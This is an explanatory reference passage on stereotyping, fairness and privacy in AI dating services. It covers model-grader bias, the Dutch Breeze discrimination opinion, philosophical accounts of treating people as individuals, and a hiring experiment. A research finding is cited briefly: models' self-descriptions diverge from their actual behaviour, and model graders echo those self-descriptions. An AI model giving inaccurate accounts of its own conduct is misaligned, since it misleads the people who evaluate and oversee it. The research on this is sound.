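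When the answer is advice instead of a number, someone has to judge whether it respects the person's wish, and researchers often use another model for this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports 541,000 judgments by 21 such graders. Their raw agreement rate was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than their agreement after correcting for chance. The gap arises because graders can often agree without noticing the same things. For example, two graders that each independently approve 90% of the answers at random will agree on 82% of them. A grader can also be very consistent because it always favours the answer in a certain position.

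Using several model graders doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model graders' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with that model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Using only model graders would therefore have made the self-descriptions look accurate. Similarly, a grader biased by the stereotype that women want frequent contact might approve a reply that tells Ruth's partner to write every day. People who don't know which model or version they are judging should check a sample of the answers, especially those given to unusual users.

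Even a flawless judge's judgments would not correlate perfectly with people's answers, because the answers contain errors. In the data of Joel and colleagues, relationship effects had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.85, so a judge who knew every special liking exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.9. Yes-or-no outcomes such as matching lose more information because they don't record how strongly each person felt.

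Errors in people's answers are a particular problem when researchers select people because their answers are unusual. Some of those people really have unusual wishes, while others misread the question or were in an odd mood. In the survey panel that Ahn and colleagues analysed, about 39% of the variation around the average answer was noise of this kind. If the same were true of romantic wishes, people who answered 2 where the average is 7 would average about 4 when they answered again. A model that predicted 4 for them would be right, but it would appear to have missed their preferences if it were scored against their first answers. Researchers can avoid this mistake by having everyone answer twice, choosing the unusual cases from the first set of answers and scoring the predictions against the second.

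## When is it wrong to judge or match one person by the pattern of a group?

A judge can predict what Ruth wants more accurately by using her group's average, but doing so may still be unfair to her. It can also affect other people. If a dating service predicts that Ruth won't like a man because women similar to her seldom like men similar to him, he loses the chance to meet her even though neither of them turned the other down.

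### AI in dating services in 2026

Daters most often use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to write messages to potential matches and to interpret the replies, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Dating apps have also added their own AI features, such as Hinge's conversation starters and profile feedback, and Tinder's Chemistry, which suggests people who suit a user's interests.

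On a newer app, Known, an AI voice interviews users. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes how Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, answered its questions for about 15 minutes. They covered her upbringing, her education, lessons from past relationships and whether she wanted something serious. Weeks later the app sent her a match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. The match was not her type, and she didn't want to pay US$15 to meet. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how Known performs on average. But a plausible summary isn't evidence of a good match, since GPT-4 gave sensible-sounding reasons for speed-dating predictions that were only slightly better than chance.

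Users can seldom check how well such systems work. Dating companies tend to keep their algorithms secret, and researchers have published little about romantic matching, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025). The Dutch app Breeze does publish a detailed description of its system. The system is a recommender (a program that ranks profiles for each user) rather than a chatbot. The version of the description dated 18 November 2026 lists the profiles a user has liked or opened, whether she went on the dates she agreed to, how she rated the date venues, and the text and photos on profiles. The system estimates both whether she will like someone and whether that person will like her. New users mostly see profiles popular with everyone, and the system learns their own tastes later. Breeze publishes no figures on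 how accurate these estimates are or how often it introduces people from different ethnic groups.

### The Breeze opinion

In 2023 Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that reviews possible discrimination, whether it could change its algorithm. Some users had complained that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity, and the company's own check suggested that the algorithm was less likely to show profiles of users with dark skin or non-Dutch origins. Breeze had about 30,000 active users a month, most of them light-skinned. It showed each of them only a handful of profiles a day, so users the algorithm disfavoured could not rely on others to keep scrolling until they found them.

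Breeze explained that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity and that its algorithm favours profiles with a high chance of a match. Some invented figures show how this could happen even if no one is more prejudiced than anyone else. Suppose 90% of an app's users are light-skinned and 10% dark-skinned, and everyone likes 30% of the profiles they see from their own group and 20% of those from the other. The table shows what would happen if the app introduced people at random and each person decided independently.

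| Profile | Viewers who like it | Introductions where both people say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned user | 29% | 8.5% |
| Dark-skinned user | 21% | 4.5% |

Dark-skinned users do worse only because most of the people who see them are light-skinned. An algorithm that favours profiles with a good record would show them less often and widen the gap. Yet on average, one in five light-skinned viewers would have liked them.

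The Institute distinguished between direct discrimination, which treats people differently because of their ethnicity, and indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages an ethnic group. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no information about ethnicity and no access to photos. It did find indirect discrimination, but it accepted Breeze's own suspicion as the basis and did not require a statistical test, so the opinion is not independent proof that the algorithm was biased.

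The Institute also did not decide whether Breeze had broken the law. A company may justify indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its method is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Breeze had not tried to show this. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it might have succeeded, depending mostly on whether another workable algorithm could find matches while disadvantaging dark-skinned users less.

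In translation, the opinion's title begins "Breeze Social B.V. does not discriminate, if it takes measures", meaning measures that stop the algorithm from disadvantaging these users. Since Breeze had offered no justification, the Institute concluded that the company was obliged to correct the effect, and that doing so would not count as positive discrimination. According to a translated passage in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, the correction would give nobody a privileged position, because Breeze would introduce the disadvantaged users only "as often as the other users". The opinion is advisory, and it leaves individual users free to prefer a particular ethnicity.

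Introducing everyone equally often is only one standard of fairness. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness measures, distinguishes how often an algorithm selects members of each group from how often it wrongly selects or rejects them. On a dating app, the second measure would count the people each user would have liked but never saw. An app could introduce two groups equally often and still choose much worse introductions for one of them.

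Breeze has since changed its system, which now combines a profile's photos and text into a numerical representation and compares this with an average of the profiles a user has accepted. Such a representation could contain information about skin colour, so the Institute's reason for ruling out direct discrimination in 2023 may not apply to the current system. Whether it applies depends on what the representation contains and how the system uses it.

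### What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

People often object that stereotyping fails to treat them as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) tests several versions of this objection on a case from 1965. Staff at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, refused to serve anyone who looked gay because the managers considered young gay customers troublemakers. Even if those customers had been rowdier on average, protesters could still have argued that the staff should throw out people who misbehaved and serve everyone else.

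Beeghly doesn't conclude that judging people by their group is always wrong. Her counterexample is a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store, sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child judges a stranger entirely by apparent group membership, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual in a way that allows for such cases. As Beeghly quotes him, we do so if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. His definition fits the weighting rule from the beginning of this reference well. A judge who estimates Ruth's wish for daily contact at 3.0 treats her as an individual, because the estimate gives her remark its proper weight, while a judge who estimates it at 6.0 does not. If Ruth has said nothing and the judge can't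 ask her, the judge can use the group average of 7.0 and still treat her as an individual.

Beeghly has two objections to using this definition as a full account of wrongful stereotyping. First, she imagines a man raised in a closed sect who rides a bus past a group of gay protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. Nothing he could reasonably have learned would have corrected him, so by this definition he doesn't fail to treat them as individuals, but his judgment is still plainly wrong. Her second objection is that the definition applies equally to objects. Someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat it as an individual but wrongs nobody, so the definition can't explain what is special about people.

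An account based on autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives, does better on the second point. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that we can respect this capacity without giving up generalisations. In a later version that Beeghly quotes, he says we must give reasonable weight to the evidence of how someone has used her autonomy, and must not judge her choices in a way that belittles her ability to make them. Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a woman at a party. A guest who expects her to pick up a baby because women generally love babies still leaves open that she may choose not to, but he rules out that choice if he thinks her biology compels her.

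On this view, Ruth's remark about daily messages deserves more attention than the baking and yoga from which a model might guess her gender, because in the remark she says how she wants to conduct her relationships. That would be so even if the hobbies predicted her wishes equally well. Beeghly replies that autonomy doesn't explain every wrong either, since the man on the bus may fully accept that the protesters chose how to live and despise them for it. She concludes that the demand to treat people as individuals covers only some wrongful stereotyping and always depends on a further moral reason, such as respect.

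In her 2025 book, Beeghly argues that no single feature makes stereotyping wrong. Prejudice, harm, disrespect and lost freedom often occur together, but wrongful stereotyping can lack any one of them. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, finds this compelling but doubts that it can settle disagreements. If two people disagree about whether a judgment is disrespectful, listing disrespect as a possible wrong won't show which of them is right. Autistic adults had a similar disagreement about the advice that models gave to users who disclosed autism.

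The legal scholar Frederick Schauer questions the distinction between judging people as individuals and judging them by group patterns. He argues that what looks like individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes" (quoted in Liu and Liang, 2020). In Liu and Liang's example, if we hear one person call another "sweetie" and infer that they are a couple, we rely on the generalisation that usually only couples talk that way. Likewise, Ruth's remark comparing messages to homework is evidence that she wants fewer of them only because people who make that comparison usually do.

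Schauer is right about how prediction works, and the weighting rule treats a group average and a personal remark as two kinds of statistical evidence. But that doesn't make them morally interchangeable. Ruth chose to make the remark, and she can clarify it if a judge misunderstands or say she has changed her mind, but she can't do anything about the average for women.

### Does it matter whether the stereotype is true?

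Avoiding stereotypes would be both more accurate and fairer if stereotypes were usually false, but Jussim and colleagues dispute that they are. They cite evidence that many people's beliefs about groups agree fairly well with measured averages. Beeghly's discussion of language suggests one reason this dispute is hard to settle. People usually express stereotypes without numbers, as in "Women are empathetic", and linguists disagree about what makes such a sentence true. On one reading, at least half of the group must have the trait, while on another, the trait only has to be more common in the group than outside it. If 10% of men and 5% of women do something, "Men do it" is false on the first reading and true on the second. Researchers can measure how accurately people estimate percentages, but the same people may draw far stronger conclusions from the sentence.

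A stereotype can also be accurate because people act on it. Women may become more empathetic, or describe themselves that way, when people raise them to value empathy and reward them for showing it. Similarly, if a dating app mostly showed women high-earning men, it could record women mostly choosing high earners, and the next version of its algorithm would then have stronger evidence for the pattern.

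Philosophers still disagree about how much a stereotype's accuracy excuses judging someone by it. A 2025 issue of the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* included a debate on Puddifoot's book *How Stereotypes Deceive Us*, with papers on accuracy as a standard and on the injustice that accurate stereotypes may involve.

The philosopher Rima Basu takes the strongest position, that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. A man might know that 80% of the women of his date's ethnicity in their city live with their parents until they marry, and conclude that she does too, but say nothing and treat her politely. If she found out, she might still feel wronged, even though he had done nothing to her. An article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for such a complaint, noting that thoughts as well as acts can be discriminatory. A manager who decides to fire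 someone for a discriminatory reason but forgets to hand over the notice has arguably had a discriminatory thought.

One way to defend Basu's conclusion is to argue, following Philosophie.ch (2022), that any particular person may be an exception to a statistical generalisation, and that we have a moral reason to take that possibility seriously because people have a right to be judged on their own merits. On this view, the man may think it 80% likely that his date lives with her parents, but he shouldn't believe outright that she does, because he hasn't ruled out that she is an exception.

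Moral considerations don't change how likely something is, so requiring people to withhold belief for moral reasons may mean making them disregard what they know. People also have little direct control over their beliefs. In many cases, the wrong might instead be contempt for the group or a refusal to reconsider. A man who would drop his assumption at the first sign that it was mistaken seems to have done little harm. The defence from exceptions may also allow too much. If he may consider the assumption 80% likely and plan the evening accordingly, his date gains little from his not fully believing it.

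The distinction is still useful in practice for a dating assistant, whether or not language models have beliefs in the relevant sense. An assistant that estimates a 70% chance that Ruth wants daily contact can either advise her partner to write every day or ask her what she prefers. The estimate is the same either way, but the assistant allows for the possibility that she is an exception only if it asks.

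### A right to be an exception

People who don't fit a pattern may deserve protection even if nobody holds a prejudiced belief about them. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that even if a rule learned from data is accurate on average, nobody should presume that it suits a particular person. They say that before making a harmful decision based on the rule, a decision-maker must take reasonable care to check that the person affected isn't an exception, and that the care required grows with the possible harm. They compare this to a 1976 decision in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

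Using more information about the person is part of that care, but Cen and Raghavan argue that it is not enough. More data can reduce some uncertainty, but the rest concerns things nobody can know yet. A college can't predict exactly how an applicant will do, because that depends partly on the friends she makes and the jobs she takes after she arrives. More detail can even make a prediction less reliable, because a program that predicts from similar people in its records will find fewer of them with every detail it adds. In their extreme example, no information available at birth could justify confining a newborn for life on a prediction of murder.

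Questionnaires have failed to predict special liking, which suggests that attraction before a first meeting involves a lot of both kinds of uncertainty. By Cen and Raghavan's reasoning, an app should therefore hesitate to use its predictions where a mistake would do serious harm. If a model suggests a cookery class for a date because most people enjoy one, a mistake would only waste an evening, so it needs little care. It should take much more care before telling someone to leave a partner, especially since models' verdicts on quarrels can change with the genders of the people involved. The harm of hiding a man from nearly every woman on an app for months may fall somewhere in between.

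The right also helps with complaints that nobody could otherwise prove. A defendant who is denied bail can't show that he would have returned for his trial, and a woman can't show that a man would have liked her if an app never introduced them. Cen and Raghavan hold that a decision-maker can violate someone's right even if the outcome remains unknown, because the violation depends on whether the decision was justified given the uncertainty and the possible harm.

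Their advice is harder to follow in dating than in court. When a decision-maker is too uncertain, they recommend the less harmful option, such as granting bail. A dating app that shows five profiles a day has no such option, because every introduction takes the place of another, so it can't presume that everybody is an exception. It could, however, reserve some introductions for people about whom its predictions are uncertain. This would also give it information it now lacks, because an app learns only how users react to the people it shows them, just as colleges learn only how the students they admit perform. Models in the invented hiring game kept their mistaken habits for the same reason.

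### Whose preferences should a dating service serve?

Respecting an individual's wishes can itself harm members of a group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite studies from the United States and Europe in which online daters tended to prefer their own ethnicity. The European study also found that, outside their own ethnic group, dark-skinned people were more likely to express a preference for light-skinned people than for others. This pattern leaves dark-skinned users with fewer matches than the evenly balanced preferences in the earlier example would.

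There are serious reasons to respect such preferences. Nobody owes anybody a date, and few choices are more personal. Someone may want a partner who shares a language or a religion, or who knows what it is like to belong to the same minority. Outsiders can't easily separate these reasons from prejudice. Introducing people who don't want to meet each other wastes their time and exposes some of them to repeated rejection. An app that overrides a user's clearly stated preferences on moral grounds also fails to treat her as an individual.

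One reason to limit the effect of these preferences is that an app's decision is different from a user's. A woman is free to decline a man after seeing his profile, but that doesn't give a company the right to decline him on her behalf. She may not share the preference. New users on Breeze mostly see popular profiles, so if popularity partly reflects the majority's ethnic preferences, those preferences will shape the suggestions even for a new user who doesn't have them. Apps also act on a much larger scale than any one dater. By repeatedly showing people the same kind of partner, they may strengthen the preferences their makers claim only to serve, although how far they do so is an empirical question.

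If the invented app introduced everyone only to their own group, each group would have 9 matches per 100 introductions. But the groups would be completely separated, and dark-skinned users, the minority, would soon run out of people to meet. If the app instead introduced people in proportion to the groups' sizes, light-skinned users would have 8.5 matches per 100 introductions, slightly fewer than before. Dark-skinned users would have 4.5, so equal exposure would not give them equal success.

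Better knowledge of individuals would ease this conflict. An app that could identify the one in five light-skinned users who would like a particular dark-skinned profile could show it to them without anyone having to give anything up. Stated preferences are a poor substitute, since people's ideals did little to predict whom they liked in the 43-country study. A filter that hides every man below a certain income may hide men the user would have liked. The study did not test whether people misjudge their ethnic preferences to the same extent.

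Designers have several options between obeying and overriding a preference. Some apps, including ones in the United States, let users filter by ethnicity, but Breeze did not offer this in 2023. Breeze now lets each user make one preference, such as height, smoking or wanting children, a strict requirement. To prevent bias, its recommender ignores what a shared community is about, such as a nationality or ethnicity. But it uses how often a user has liked members of a community she belongs to, and Breeze acknowledges that this can still reflect ethnic preferences, in either direction.

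The hardest case is a preference that an app has learned from the user herself. If she has liked 60 of 200 white men and none of 50 Black men, the app has good individual evidence about her, and on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition it should use that evidence. The Black men it then hides from her could object that she might have liked one of them. A reasonable compromise is to let her history affect the order of her suggestions without ever reducing a group's chance of being shown to zero. This serves her slightly less well than a perfect prediction would, but no app has one, and she can still say no while the app keeps testing its prediction about her.

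### What better prediction costs in privacy

An app has to know more about people to judge them less by their groups. Known asked Lansley about her upbringing and past relationships, and Breeze records which profiles its users like and whether they go on the dates they agree to. This data can embarrass or endanger people if it leaks, and some of it concerns former partners who never agreed to share it.

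The weighting rule suggests that much of this data may not be worth collecting. One clear remark on the subject cuts the typical error in Ruth's group from 2.0 points to 0.9, but four more remarks, equally clear and independent of the first, reduce it only to 0.4. Similarly, hundreds of answers on other subjects made digital twins barely more accurate than a few demographic facts did. To learn how often Ruth likes to hear from a partner, an app should ask her that question, and it has little reason to ask about her childhood.

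People who refuse to answer have a different problem. With no personal evidence, the best estimate for them is their group's average, so a private person with unusual tastes will receive the most stereotyped suggestions. Because Lippert-Rasmussen's definition includes the word "reasonably", an app doesn't wrong someone by leaving her private messages unread, even if it could get the information no other way. It could also tell her that a suggestion is only a guess based on people like her, so that she can decide whether a better one is worth the disclosure.

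Checking for discrimination also requires sensitive data. Breeze can't tell whether it introduces dark-skinned users as often as others without some information about which users are dark-skinned, and European data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity data. Crul (2024), the Breeze analyst who raised the original concern, later gave a talk on these rules and their exceptions. Removing ethnicity from the data prevents its direct use but makes indirect discrimination harder to detect.

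### Would a human judge do better?

A human matchmaker could ask people about themselves, but people often settle for the group average even when better information is easy to get. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, showed this in a simulated hiring experiment. They gave 200 people a short maths and science test and classed the top half as above the bar. Other participants then judged whether particular candidates were above it. They saw each candidate's gender and a few irrelevant preferences, such as whether the candidate preferred beach or mountain holidays. They also knew what share of the men and of the women in the pool were above the bar, which was always 40% or 60%.

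Some of these evaluators could buy up to five hints about each candidate. Each hint was right 75% of the time and cost five cents, while a correct judgment could earn a bonus of $7 instead of 50 cents. The researchers gave evaluators a small task for every hint they skipped, so skipping saved no time. Evaluators bought no hints in nearly a quarter of cases, and the median was two. An evaluator who followed Bayes' rule would always have bought at least three.

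Their judgments were wrong 25% of the time. Other evaluators, who had to look at all five hints, were wrong 16% of the time. We can compare these figures with the error rate of a judge who combines the hints and the group's share perfectly.

| Hints seen | Errors by a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |

People who chose how much to learn therefore did no better than a perfect judge with one hint. Those who saw all five hints did about as well as a perfect judge with three, so they also used the hints poorly. People more often misjudged candidates who were unusual for their group, such as strong candidates from a group in which only 40% were above the bar.

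Evaluators did not favour men or women overall, but they exaggerated the contrast between them. When evaluators could choose how many hints to buy, and 60% of a candidate's gender was above the bar, they were 6 percentage points more likely to place the candidate above it if the other gender's share was 40% than if it was also 60%. The other gender's share was irrelevant to the candidate's chances. The evaluators who bought no hints had shown the most of this bias in their first guesses, so they had the greatest need for information about the individual.

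The experiment makes it unsafe to assume that a person would see Ruth as an individual where a model would not, even though judging test results is very different from judging attraction and a matchmaker may enjoy getting to know her clients through conversation. Software can more easily ask people about themselves, because an app can interview every user at little extra cost. But models' weak predictions of individuals show that a model can have a person's answers without using them.

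Automated mistakes can also spread further than human ones. Cen and Raghavan note that people tend to make varied mistakes, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may appeal to another, while a widely used algorithm can reject the same applicant everywhere. Similarly, a man whom one of Ruth's friends would never think to introduce to her may meet her through another friend. But if both friends rely on the same app, and it has learned that people like him are seldom popular, it may never show him to either of them.
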